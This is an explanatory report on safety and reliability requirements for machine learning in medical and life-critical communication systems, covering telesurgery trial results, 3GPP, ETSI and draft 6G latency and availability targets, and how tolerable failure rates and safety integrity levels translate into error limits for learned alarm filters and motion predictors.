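# Safety and reliability requirements for machine learning in medical and life-critical communication systems

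## Which communication systems are life-critical, and where does machine learning enter them?

A life-critical communication system is one in which a lost, late or wrong message can lead to death or serious injury. Hospitals, ambulance services and emergency call centres depend on many such systems, and engineers are now adding machine learning to them. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to past examples, called training data, instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Safety and reliability requirements for a learned component state how often it may give a wrong output, a late one or none at all, under which conditions, and what must happen when it does.

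Standards bodies use narrower definitions. *Service requirements for the 5G system*, from 3GPP, the organisation that standardises mobile networks, limits critical medical applications to those "involved in the delivery of care for patient's survival". This includes robotic surgery but excludes a call to an emergency number. A wider definition would classify a system by what happens to someone if a message does not arrive or arrives wrong.

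### Five cases

In telesurgery, a surgeon at a console controls a robot at the patient's side over a network. The network carries the surgeon's hand movements to the robot as commands and returns video from a camera inside the patient's body, which the surgeon uses to steer. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of telesurgery, with 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals and distances of 1,000 to 2,800 km. Dedicated lines carried the commands and surgical video, and only the video conference between the two teams used 5G. A local surgeon could take over from a second console in the operating room, but none of the 32 remote operations required this. Telesurgery is at an earlier stage in the United States. WDBO's *An AdventHealth surgeon successfully performed remote telesurgery on a patient* (2026)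 describes a prostate removal that October as part of a "pioneering telesurgery study".

Wireless patient monitoring replaces the cables between a patient and a bedside monitor with radio. Sensors measure heart rhythm, breathing or blood oxygen, and the system raises an alarm when a reading looks dangerous. Several small sensors on or in one body can form a body-area network, a very short-range, low-power radio network. The amount of data is small, but the task is difficult because thousands of routine readings may pass before a dangerous one.

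Implant telemetry is the radio link between an implanted device, such as a pacemaker, and a receiver outside the body. The implant sends readings and warnings over this link and can receive new settings from a clinician. It normally continues treatment without the link, so a lost reading is seldom an immediate danger, but a wrong setting can be. Retransmissions also drain the implant's battery, which may require surgery to replace.

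Ambulance links let a hospital doctor see and question a patient on the road, but they often fail. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* (Qureshi, Manalastas and colleagues, 2022), a review with authors from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a Brussels study with 43 attempted teleconsultations over 3G and 4G. The signal dropped temporarily in six sessions, for between 38 seconds and almost six minutes, and permanently in five more. In a Berlin pilot, sound and picture failed in 18 of 30 staged stroke assessments. Those networks are old, but poor coverage, metal vehicle walls and frequent changes of base station remain physical causes of failure.

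Emergency calls carry the caller's voice and, usually, an estimate of their position. Police, fire and ambulance crews use mission-critical voice, which connects them over push-to-talk group channels. Demand for both peaks during disasters, when the network may be damaged.

The network operator differs between these cases. A 3GPP (2019) study of medical uses of 5G separates care in which staff and patient are in the same building from care at a distance. Private indoor networks serve the former, and public mobile networks serve first responders on the move. A hospital can decide what software runs in its own network, but an ambulance crew has to use the public network with any machine learning components the operator has enabled.

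### Packets, delays and the tail

Networks cut data into packets, short blocks that travel separately. Latency is the time between sending a message and receiving it. End-to-end latency covers the whole path, including every queue and processing step. Jitter is the variation in arrival times from packet to packet.

The Chinese trial shows why average latency is not enough. On the 2,800 km route between Beijing and Urumqi, the longest in the trial, Wang and colleagues measured a mean round trip of 47.5 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.08. The Hangzhou route was less than half as long and had a lower mean, 30.6 milliseconds, but its standard deviation was 5.7, about seventy times larger. A surgeon can adapt to a constant delay more easily than to one that keeps changing. The kind of network also matters. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies*, a review, cites a 2020 experiment in which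 surgeons operated on a pig over 5G from about 3,000 km away, with an average network delay of 264 milliseconds. That is more than five times the Beijing–Urumqi mean, although the two teams may not have measured quite the same thing.

Even a standard deviation gives little information about the tail, the rare extreme values of a distribution. A link can have an average delay of 20 milliseconds and still hold back one packet in a hundred thousand for half a second. That hardly matters for video streaming, but it matters a great deal if the packet carries a command to stop cutting, however low the average delay is.

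### Reliability, availability and safety

*A Comprehensive Survey of 5G URLLC and Challenges in the 6G Era* (Haque, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) defines packet reliability as the share of packets that arrive correctly within their deadline, so an intact packet that arrives late counts as a failure. Haque and colleagues also explain that reliability conflicts with low latency because a sender can protect a message by repeating it or adding redundant bits, but both take time.

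Service availability is the share of time in which the communication service works as the application requires. Two links with the same packet reliability can differ in availability. For example, a heart monitor that sends one packet a second sends 86,400 a day. If the link loses 86 of them, its packet reliability is about 99.9%, whether the losses are scattered over the day or consecutive. If the monitor can tolerate a gap of a second or two, the scattered losses don't interrupt the service, but 86 consecutive losses leave the patient unobserved for nearly a minute and a half.

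Safety concerns harm, so a system can be safe even if it rarely works. A surgical robot that freezes and hands control to the local surgeon whenever a packet is late would stop many times an hour on a bad line. It would be nearly useless for telesurgery but still safe, provided that stopping does no damage and a competent surgeon is at the second console. Milder cases have occurred. *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy*, a study of liver operations over 1,200 km, reports an interruption of about three minutes after a network cable became disconnected, with no complications. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the only failure was in the local-surgery group, where equipment crushed a cable before anaesthesia and made the robot unavailable. The patient was unharmed and had a successful operation three days later.

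A link can also be reliable and available but still dangerous, for example if it delivers every packet on time but carries the wrong patient's alarm limits.

How much safety and availability differ depends on whether the application can stop without causing harm. Telesurgery can if there is a staffed local console. An emergency call cannot, nor can a monitor whose alarm is the only warning a nurse will get, so for these a failure to transmit is itself a hazard.

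### Four places for learned components

In this field, machine learning has been researched longest for the radio link. A radio signal reflects off walls and fades as people move, so a receiver has to estimate the distortion (channel estimation) before it can recover the data. Base stations also have to choose a beam direction and decide how densely to pack bits into the signal (link adaptation). *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (Ye, Li and Juang, 2026) describes neural networks that estimate the channel and detect the data in one step, and that cope well with hardware imperfections. Ye, Li and Juang also see a continuing gap between simulation results and models fit for deployment. Fully learned receivers are still largely confined to research.

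Link adaptation has gone further, and in late 2026 it stood somewhere between commercial trial and deployment. Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale commercial trials in May of a neural-network scheduler on T-Mobile's live 5G traffic in the United States. The scheduler predicts fast-changing radio conditions and runs on the base station's own hardware. Ericsson reported close to 10% more data per unit of spectrum and up to 15% higher download throughput than with rule-based methods. *Ericsson AI in RAN* (de Looper) reports that Ericsson began selling a package with this scheduler and learned beam control in June, and that T-Mobile was aiming for full deployment in the third quarter. The Australian operator Optus has also reported gains in link adaptation on its live network, though *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) notes that spreading such features across equipment from several vendors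 remains hard. The published gains measure capacity, not how often packets arrive very late or badly damaged, which is what an alarm depends on.

Network control acts more slowly and over a larger area. It decides who may transmit when, how much power to use and where to add capacity. Machine learning is in routine use here. Tomás (2026), in *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience*, reports more than 11,000 automatic capacity adjustments in 12 cities during the 2026 World Cup. The technical advantage of learning is speed. Ye and colleagues give the example of power control, where a conventional algorithm has to iterate towards a good answer for each new network state. A neural network trained on that algorithm's answers can closely approximate them in a single pass. The approximation is trustworthy only while network conditions resemble those in the training data, which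 may not be the case during a stadium evacuation.

Prediction for ambulances is less mature. One research algorithm in the review by Qureshi and colleagues predicts an ambulance's next location from its past locations, which could help a network prepare the connection before the ambulance arrives. Its accuracy ranged from 75% to 100%. At the lower end, one prediction in four is wrong, so the ordinary method of switching base stations would still have to work without a correct prediction.

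The data path handles the content itself, and models there can compress data before sending, enhance video after receipt, or predict a surgeon's next movement to hide a delay. In a research example for ambulances from the same review, a model chooses video settings as bandwidth changes. It predicted picture quality with a median error below 1% and the required data rate to within 10%. More radical designs train the sender and receiver together. Ye and colleagues describe DeepSC, an early system for text whose training rewards preserving the meaning of a sentence instead of its exact bits. That may suit a chat message, but it is much harder to accept for a drug dose, where every digit must be exact.

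The last stage is interpretation, where software interprets what the received data mean for a patient. Learned alarm filters are meant to suppress the false alarms that wear nurses out, and learned triage tools rank emergency calls by urgency. Suppose a model monitors live emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to suspected cardiac arrests. A test of whether it helps has to compare dispatchers who get the alerts with dispatchers who do not, and measure whether the first group recognises more arrests or recognises them sooner. Accuracy on recorded calls is not enough, because even a correct alert does not help if the dispatcher has already decided.

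### Late, missing and wrong

A learned component can fail its user in three ways: its output can be late, missing, or wrong without anyone noticing.

Conventional networks have a well-tried way to turn the worst of these failures, a wrong message, into a missing or late one. Each packet carries a check value that the sender computes from its contents. If noise alters the bits, the check almost always fails and the receiver discards the packet. The receiver can then request another copy, which arrives late, and a clock is enough to detect the delay. No comparable check value exists for a learned judgement. When a model reconstructs a plausible but false heartbeat, every later check on the bits will pass, because the bits are exactly those the model produced.

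A patient on a general ward might wear a chest patch that compresses the heart trace with a small learned model to save battery. If the patient develops a dangerous rhythm that was rare in the training data, the model may make it look more normal, so that the trace is wrong before the patch sends it. If the model runs too slowly on the patch's weak processor, the patch starts sending the trace late.

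The patch then transmits. If a learned link-adaptation function overestimates the radio conditions, it will pack the bits too densely, and the packet will fail its error check. The patch can resend the packet, which adds delay, but after enough failed attempts it stops trying and the message is lost. At the base station, a learned scheduler may have ranked the patch's regular, low-volume traffic below a video call. Each wait is short, but on a busy evening the total may exceed the delay the alarm allows.

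An alarm filter on the hospital's server examines the trace. If the filter crashes, it produces no output. It can also run at full speed but misclassify the rhythm as an artefact of the patient turning over. No alarm goes out, and this failure is harder to notice because every packet arrived on time and the network's statistics show no fault. If the filter does pass the alarm, the alarm still has to reach the nurse's phone over another radio link, with the same risk of delay and loss.

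The nurse, who has only the phone to rely on, will eventually see a late alarm. If an alarm is missing or wrongly suppressed, the screen stays blank, just as it does when the patient is well. A separate signal confirming that the patch, the link and the filter are still working could reveal a breakdown in one of them, but it would not show that the filter had suppressed an alarm by mistake.

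## What reliability and latency do these systems require?

Standards bodies have set latency and reliability requirements for medical communication, mostly for surgery and imaging. The most detailed come from two 3GPP specifications. TS 22.104 covers control traffic, such as commands to a robot, and ETSI published the European edition as *5G; Service requirements for cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains* (2024). TS 22.263, *Service requirements for Video, Imaging and Audio for Professional Applications (VIAPA)*, covers pictures and sound. In the table below, "one room" means that everything runs over a private network inside an operating room. The remote rows assume a public mobile network.

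| Use | Service availability | Mean time between failures | Maximum latency | Survival time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic surgery, one room | over 99.999999% | over 10 years | under 2 ms | 1 ms | ETSI |
| Remote surgery | over 99.9999% | over 1 year | under 20 ms | 1 ms | ETSI |
| Remote diagnosis with a robot | over 99.999% | well over 1 month, under 1 year | under 20 ms | 1 ms | ETSI |
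| Medical video, one room | over 99.99999% | over 1 year | under 1 ms | about 8 ms | 3GPP |
| Video for remote surgery | over 99.9999% | over 1 year | under 20 ms | about 16 ms | 3GPP |
| Video for remote examination | over 99.99% | over 1 month | under 20 ms | about 16 ms | 3GPP |

Nearly all the medical rows assume stationary equipment, although ETSI gives an ultrasound probe in an ambulance as an example of remote diagnosis. The exception is a 3GPP row for live CT or MR scans, which allows speeds of up to 150 km/h and a latency of up to 100 ms. None of the medical rows describes a bedside alarm or an emergency call. For alarms in general, ETSI describes a pattern in which the receiver acknowledges each alarm. If no acknowledgement arrives within a preset time, the sender repeats the alarm or starts a failure response. This protects against the network losing an alarm, but it doesn't help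 if a learned filter stops the alarm from being sent.

### What each figure means

In the surgery rows, the console and the robot exchange a message every millisecond. Some surgical robots need this rate for haptic feedback, which lets the surgeon feel the resistance at the tip of an instrument. ETSI puts the bandwidth of human touch at about 400 hertz, so haptic systems generally update about 1,000 times a second. In each cycle the console sends new target positions to around 40 motors, and about as many sensors send back readings of force, speed and position.

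The latency figures run one way, from sender to receiver, and they are maximums, not averages.

Survival time is how long the application can continue without an expected message. In ETSI's description, the robot keeps running and waits when a message misses its deadline. If a correct message arrives before the survival time ends, the service has not failed. Otherwise the service counts as down, and the robot moves to a predefined state, such as a safe stop. The service is up again as soon as messages resume, but the robot may take longer to restart, so a network gap of a few milliseconds can interrupt the surgeon for several seconds.

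Service availability is the share of time a service is working, so a target of 99.9999% allows 31.5 seconds of downtime a year. The target for surgery in one room, 99.999999%, allows about a third of a second.

Mean time between failures is the average time the service runs before it goes down. It is a separate requirement because the same total downtime can be split into few or many outages. A link could use up its 31.5 seconds in one outage a year, or in about 31,500 outages of a millisecond each, which would stop the robot every 17 minutes. ETSI sets the same availability target, 99.999999%, for surgery and for the emergency stop on a mobile control panel in a factory, but the mean time between failures is ten years for surgery and one day for the emergency stop.

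A service that averages one year between failures can still fail in its first year. Engineers usually assume that failures come at random, so some intervals are much shorter than the average. Under this assumption, the chance that the service fails during an operation of two and a half hours is about one in 3,500 with a mean of one year, and about one in 35,000 with a mean of ten years.

The figures also depend on where engineers measure. In 3GPP's usage, reliability covers the path between the two end points of the network, while availability extends to the interfaces where applications hand over and collect their messages. ETSI gives the example of a network that delivers every packet to the far end point on time, but the packets never reach the application, so reliability is 100% and availability is zero. A learned decompressor running on the receiving device could cause this kind of failure.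 A learned alarm filter is part of the application, so its mistakes would appear in neither figure.

### Two losses in a row

The system sends the robot a message every millisecond. The robot's survival time, which is how long it can keep operating without an expected message, is also one millisecond, so it can tolerate one missing message but not two in a row.

Suppose the network loses each packet independently with probability *p*. The probability that two particular neighbouring packets are both lost is then *p*², and availability is about 1 − *p*². If the network loses one packet in 10,000, *p*² is one in 100 million and availability is 99.999999%. ETSI lists the same pair of values in a table of examples. A network with a packet reliability of only 99.99% therefore appears to reach the availability target for surgery in one room.

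It fails the other target, ten years between failures. At 1,000 messages a second, 100 million messages take 100,000 seconds, so a double loss interrupts the service about every 28 hours. Ten years contain about 316 billion messages. For one double loss in that time, *p*² must be one in 316 billion, so *p* must be about 1.8 in a million. The target for time between failures therefore requires a packet loss rate more than 50 times lower than the availability target does.

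| Packet loss | Relation between losses | Availability | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | independent | 99.9999% | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | independent | 99.999999% | 28 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | independent | 99.99999999% | 116 days |
| 1.8 in a million | independent | 99.9999999997% | 10 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | a loss makes the next one 10% likely | 99.999% | about 100 seconds |

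In the last row, packet losses are no longer assumed to be independent. A network that loses one packet in 10,000 loses one about every ten seconds. If one loss in ten is followed by another, the service fails about every 100 seconds, roughly a thousand times as often as with independent losses, even though the average packet loss is the same. To reach ten years between failures, the network could lose only about ten packets in that time.

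ETSI calls independent packet losses "an unrealistic assumption" in many cases. A person who walks between an antenna and a robot is still in the way a millisecond later, so the next packet may be lost too. Interference and full queues also last longer than one packet.

Learned components are likely to produce clustered errors for a similar reason. A link-adaptation model that overestimates the radio conditions receives nearly the same input a millisecond later, so it will probably overestimate them again. Average packet loss doesn't show clustering, so a useful test would also record how long each run of losses lasts.

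### What surgeons have worked with

The clinical evidence comes mostly from fixed lines, and it shows surgeons coping with much longer delays than the specifications permit.

The only randomised evidence comes from a Chinese trial by Wang and colleagues, which ran from December 2023 to June 2024. Patients needed removal of the prostate or part of a kidney. The team screened 381 people and randomly assigned 72, 36 to a remote surgeon and 36 to a surgeon in the same hospital. Both groups had the same type of robot. Nine patients withdrew because they lacked confidence in Chinese-made robots and in telesurgery, leaving 32 remote and 31 local operations. Every surgeon had completed more than 500 robotic operations.

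The trial had a non-inferiority design, which means it tested whether the new method lowered the probability of success, compared with the old one, by more than a preset margin of 10 percentage points. An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps, injured no large blood vessel or neighbouring organ, and needed no change of method. A handover to the local surgeon or a postponement because of a system fault would have counted as a failure.

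All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The main analysis included all 72 patients, using statistical estimates for those who had withdrawn, and adjusted for differences between surgeons. It estimated that the probability of success was 2 percentage points higher for telesurgery than for local surgery, with a 95% credible interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. The probability that telesurgery was within the margin was 0.99. Operating time, blood loss and recovery did not differ substantially.

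Dedicated fixed lines with a capacity of 60 megabits per second carried everything except the 5G conference link. The mean round-trip time was 20.1 ms on the shortest route, 1,000 km between Beijing and Hefei, and 47.5 ms on the longest. The system lost an average of 0 to 1.5 video frames per operation, depending on the route.

This is good evidence that experienced surgeons can perform these two operations over a well-prepared fixed line with a local colleague in reserve, but it provides little evidence about the reliability figures in the specifications. A margin of 10 percentage points is much larger than a failure rate of one operation in 3,500, and the 32 remote operations lasted only about 80 hours in total, far too little to test a target of one failure a year. The technical measurements covered delay, lost video frames and malfunctions, but not the share of commands that arrived late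 or not at all. The surgical teams judged success themselves, although by criteria fixed in advance, and the robot's manufacturer employed some of the investigators.

*Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial of 18 operations between four cities, all completed remotely, with no comparison group. The system could switch between a dedicated line, commercial broadband and 5G. The mean round-trip delay ranged from 16.6 ms over 450 km to 53.3 ms over 2,200 km, and the system lost no video frames. The paper reports delays by pair of cities, not by type of connection, so the results do not show how 5G performed on its own.

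Tai and colleagues also measured delays outside the network. Compressing and decompressing the video took 20 ms, and displaying it took about another 20 ms. If these delays add to the network delay, the surgeon on the longest route saw the result of a movement after about 93 ms, and the network caused little more than half of that delay.

The two Chinese trials both tested connections between Beijing and Hangzhou and between Beijing and Hefei. For Beijing and Hangzhou, Tai and colleagues recorded a standard deviation of 0.15 ms in their single operation, while Wang and colleagues found 5.7 ms in their larger trial. For Beijing and Hefei, Tai and colleagues recorded 3.15 ms and Wang and colleagues 0.06 ms. The lines or their settings may have differed, but a steady connection during one operation did not guarantee that the same city pair would be equally steady in the next trial.

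Much longer delays have also proved workable. Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care*, report five prostate and kidney operations on patients in Kuwait by a surgeon in Shanghai, about 7,000 km away. The round trip averaged about 164 ms in the last four operations, over fibre with 5G as a back-up in Kuwait. In the first it averaged 181 ms, with a few delays above 300 ms that lasted a second or two. The system switched to the back-up connection, and the surgeon did not notice the delays. There were no complications, and the local surgeon never had to take over. The team operated outside peak network hours, so the figures reflect favourable conditions.

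*Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* (Terra, de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare comparison of wired and 5G connections in a Brazilian programme. In practice tasks without a patient, 23 surgeons used a wired connection and five used a private 5G network. Median latency was 12.0 ms by wire and 32.4 ms over 5G, and median jitter was 6.8 ms and 30.8 ms respectively. Packet loss did not differ significantly. The team then performed two lung operations, both over 10 km of fibre rather than 5G, with a latency of no more than 12 ms.

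Five surgeons are a small sample, and the practice sessions recorded network performance only about every five minutes. A robot that receives 1,000 messages a second would receive 300,000 between two readings, so the comparison shows typical delay but not rare, long delays. 5G can also support real operations. Terra and colleagues cite a 2024 lung operation in China over about 5,000 km on a dedicated 5G network, with an average delay of around 100 ms.

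### Why the specifications and the clinical results differ

Part of the difference arises because the specifications limit one-way delay, while the trials report round-trip delay. If both directions take equally long, the 47.5 ms round trip between Beijing and Urumqi is about 24 ms each way, slightly above the limit for remote surgery, and the other three routes in the trial by Wang and colleagues fall below it. But these are averages, and the limit applies to every message.

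Distance sets a minimum latency, because light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. For remote surgery, ETSI assumes that surgeon and patient are less than 400 km apart, so transmission through the fibre takes up to 2 ms and leaves 18 ms of the 20 ms limit for everything else. Aldousari and colleagues put the full signal path from Shanghai to Kuwait and back at 28,000 km. Light takes 140 ms to travel that far in fibre, or 70 ms each way, so no improvement in radio technology could bring the connection near 20 ms each way.

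The specifications' control figures also assume a more demanding kind of surgery, in which the surgeon receives force feedback through the network 1,000 times a second. Wang and colleagues describe the Chinese trial's network as carrying control signals to the robot and camera images back. A surgeon who works by sight can slow down, wait for the picture and adapt to a steady delay. ETSI's relaxed figures for remote surgery assume less complex procedures and more experienced surgeons who can cope with longer latencies. The trials suggest that ETSI was too cautious about the procedures, since they included removing part of a kidney, which is not a simple operation.

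Video data rates also differ. 3GPP allows for up to 6 gigabits per second for remote surgical video in ultra-high definition, while the system of Tai and colleagues sent an average of 12.8 megabits per second, nearly 500 times less. Strong compression made the operations possible on ordinary lines, but it took 20 ms and made each lost packet more serious, because each packet held more of the picture.

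For radio links, the strictest figures are hard to reach even in theory. *Is Classical Error Control Ready for IMT-2030?* (2026) breaks down the time a short 5G transmission takes. Under one common setting, the signal itself lasts only 0.071 ms, but standard processing in the device adds 0.786 ms. A single retransmission brings the total to 1.96 ms. The limit for surgery in one room is 2 ms, so a network with this equipment could resend a lost packet at most once, leaving almost no time for the rest of the path. Faster devices reduce the total with one retransmission to 1 ms.

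The specification and the Kuwait operations differ most in what happens after a failure. The specification sets a survival time of one millisecond. In Kuwait, the local team was to take over if latency stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes, or at once if the network failed and the picture or sound disappeared. Aldousari and colleagues could use a much looser rule for delay because an experienced surgeon was in the room and the system could hand over control in under five seconds. Without that surgeon, the same network would need to meet a far stricter requirement.

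Clinicians have not agreed on a maximum delay. Aldousari and colleagues cite 100 to 300 ms as safe. The Brazilian team set its limit at 200 ms, following a 2022 resolution of Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine, and Tai and colleagues cite research in which surgeons did not notice delays below 200 ms. For surgery guided by sight, these limits have better clinical support than the 20 ms figure. The clinical reports do not establish how rarely the connection may fail, because none covers enough hours to measure that.

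### Two versions of the North American requirements

The Next G Alliance is a North American industry group preparing for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. It is part of ATIS, a telecommunications standards organisation. Two undated versions of its requirements for remote surgery are online, and they differ greatly.

| Requirement | ATIS's *Remote Robotic Surgery* | Next G Alliance's *Remote Robotic Laproscopic Telesurgery* |
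|---|---|---|
| Latency, one way | under 10 ms | under 50 ms to the device; under 10 ms from it, with a note that allows 50 ms |
| Jitter | microseconds | 5 to 10 ms |
| Availability | over 99.9% | over 99.9999% |
| Packet loss | under 0.001% | at most 0.0001% according to the note |
| Survival time | over 100 ms | over 100 ms |

The Next G Alliance version has explanatory notes and covers only robotic keyhole surgery, and it is probably the later one. It permits up to five times as much delay but a thousand times less downtime. An availability of 99.9% would allow almost nine hours of outage a year, which is hard to reconcile with both versions' "safety critical" label. According to the notes, microsecond jitter is unrealistic over a whole connection and satellite links are too slow, although ATIS lists satellite as an option. These changes fit the clinical evidence, in which surgeons adapted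 to long delays provided the connection was steady.

The annotated version is still inconsistent. It has two values for latency from the device, and a note describes the packet-loss limit as "aligned to five-nines service" although the availability target has six nines.

With a survival time of over 100 ms and one message per millisecond, the robot would stop only after more than 100 losses in a row. Independent losses would almost never produce such a run, even on a poor link, so nearly all interruptions would come from longer events, such as a failed handover between base stations or a disconnected cable. A requirement for average packet loss would therefore do little for safety, and the length of outages would matter far more.

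Both versions also mark an AI service as required for remote surgery, but specify no deadline or error rate for its output. The closest figures are limits of 1% each for false alarms and missed detections, listed alongside the requirements for radio sensing. A designer who applied that 1% limit to a learned function in the control path would allow it to be wrong 10,000 times as often as the network may lose a packet.

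### The draft 6G requirements

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, sets the minimum performance a radio technology must reach to count as 6G, which it officially calls IMT-2030. According to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026), an expert group agreed on a draft with 20 technical requirements in February 2026 and sent it to the responsible committee, Study Group 5, for approval at a meeting on 1 December. No report of the outcome had appeared by 5 December 2026, so the figures should count as a draft.

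Only members can read the draft, but other publications give its main values. The relevant class is hyper-reliable and low-latency communication, the successor to 5G's ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC). *6G* (2026) gives a maximum latency of 1 ms and a reliability of 99.999% for a 32-byte packet at the edge of the coverage area. For immersive video and similar services, the latency limit is 4 ms. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026) confirms 1 ms and 99.999% as the baseline and adds a reliability figure of 99.9999% for safety-critical uses. That figure comes from a separate 3GPP study, not the ITU.

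For a surgical robot with one message per millisecond and a survival time of one message interval, the baseline packet reliability of 99.999% is not enough. If losses are independent, it leads to an interruption about every 116 days, while the specifications require more than one year between interruptions for remote surgery and more than ten for surgery in one room. At 99.9999%, the time between interruptions rises to about 32 years, but only if losses do not cluster. Messages in the surgery rows are also 250 to 2,000 bytes long, and longer messages are harder to deliver within the same time and error limits.

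The planned test environments are also far from those of medical use. Lee's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization* lists seven standard environments for assessing the candidate technologies, and the environment for hyper-reliable communication is a factory hall. A hospital ward has different walls and equipment, and a moving ambulance has little in common with either. The ITU states that the requirements do not guarantee performance in real deployments.

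The ITU requirements also apply only to the radio interface. IEEE ComSoc's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026) notes that 3GPP will specify the core network with its own performance requirements. A surgeon's command also has to pass through that core network, often a long fixed line, and the software at both ends, so it could arrive too late even if the 6G radio link met every ITU requirement.

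## How is a safety requirement set for one learned component?

Standards bodies set targets for a whole communication service but give no error rate for a single model inside it. To derive that rate, safety engineers identify a hazard to the patient, judge how severe the harm could be and set a tolerable rate for it. They then trace the possible causes and give each component a share of the permitted failures.

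### From a hazard to a tolerable rate

A hazard is a potential source of harm. For a patient on a wireless heart monitor, one hazard is that a dangerous rhythm occurs and no alarm reaches a nurse. This could happen, for example, because a learned filter misclassifies the rhythm as patient movement or because a battery is flat.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so engineers set lower tolerable failure rates where the harm would be worse. Aviation regulators publish a scale for this. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies it to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. Pilots also watch for these signs, so a failed warning only slightly reduces the safety margin, and the scale permits one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety (the part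 of safety that depends on a protective function working correctly or failing safely), doesn't prescribe a tolerable rate, so those who assess the heart monitor have to justify their own.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital accepts at most one death from missed alarms per ten million monitored hours, and that one missed alarm in ten is fatal because staff find the other nine patients in time. The tolerable rate is then one missed alarm per million hours. At that rate, a hospital with 500 beds monitored around the clock, or about 4.4 million hours a year, would still miss about four alarms a year.

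The choice of technology does not change this rate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI in safety functions, states that the required level of safety does not depend on whether the system uses AI.

IEC 61508 groups permitted failure rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

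| SIL | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as an average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

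According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a low-demand function is one that has to act no more than once a year. The heart alarm will act more often, so the hourly column applies. One missed alarm per million hours is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A function with exactly that rate counts as SIL 1, and any lower rate reaches SIL 2. For comparison, a 5G service that only just met the strictest target for surgery, ten years between failures, would fall slightly short of SIL 1 if every outage were dangerous.

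### A filter on a heart-rhythm alarm

Suppose dangerous rhythms occur once per 1,000 monitored hours and the system may miss one per million hours. A million hours would contain 1,000 such rhythms, so the permitted miss probability is 1 in 1,000. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the same formula for low-demand functions, dividing the tolerable hazard rate by the demand rate. The formula is useful here too because it converts an hourly rate into a probability for each event.

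The filter cannot use all of this allowance, because the link and the nurse's display can also lose an alarm. Engineers show how failures combine in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the hazard and branches down into its causes. If any one failure is enough to cause the hazard, they add the probabilities, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small. For example, they might allow the filter to miss 5 events in 10,000, the link 3 and the display 2. If the hazard requires two components to fail together, they multiply the probabilities, but only if the failures are independent. A second alarm route that independently missed one event in ten would let the first route miss ten times as many.

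A fault tree can miss hazards if its list of causes is incomplete. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of adverse events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration for devices with machine learning. More than 80% of the events involved problems acquiring data, with the device capturing wrong data or none. An analysis confined to the model's accuracy would have missed most of these events. Mitra and colleagues favour system-theoretic analysis, which also covers unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. For example, a filter might wait ten seconds to confirm a rhythm while the display discards any alarm more than ten seconds old.

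The result also depends on the ward. In an intensive care unit with one dangerous rhythm per 100 hours, the same tolerable rate would permit only one miss in 10,000, so a filter good enough for a general ward might not be good enough there. False alarms need a separate limit, because a filter that suppressed nothing would miss no events but would also remove no false alarms.

### A predictor that acts every millisecond

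Suppose that a learned model predicts the surgeon's next hand movement and the robot acts on a new prediction every millisecond, so the model makes 3.6 million decisions an hour. If the tolerable rate is again one dangerous error per million hours, and every error is harmful, the model may be wrong at most once in 3.6 trillion decisions, or about 3 times in 10 trillion. The robot would take 317 years to make 10 trillion decisions. These figures are also illustrative.

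Both models are allowed to cause the same number of dangerous failures per hour, but the limit for each prediction is 3.6 billion times stricter than the alarm filter's limit of 1 missed alarm per 1,000 dangerous rhythms. This is because the alarm filter, although it also produces outputs all day, can miss an alarm only when a dangerous rhythm occurs.

In practice, few prediction errors would be harmful, since a robot arm barely moves in a millisecond and the next prediction may correct the error. If harm required two wrong predictions in a row and errors were independent, one error in 1.9 million predictions would be acceptable. If harm required three, the limit would be about one in 15,000. But wrong predictions, like lost packets, are likely to cluster, so a designer who relied on these looser limits could badly underestimate the danger.

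Pai's aircraft example shows how large the underestimate can be. The model may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. It examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six. If misses are independent, the model can meet this requirement while missing the sign in up to about 12% of images. Pai sets the limit at 10%, at which the system would miss about one sign in 20,000. But if misses always affected all 12 images together, for instance because of glare, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times more than permitted. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, uses the assumption only to set the requirement, and calls for verification on realistic, correlated data. That verification has to count missed signs as well as missed images, because a model that meets the image limit can still miss too many signs.

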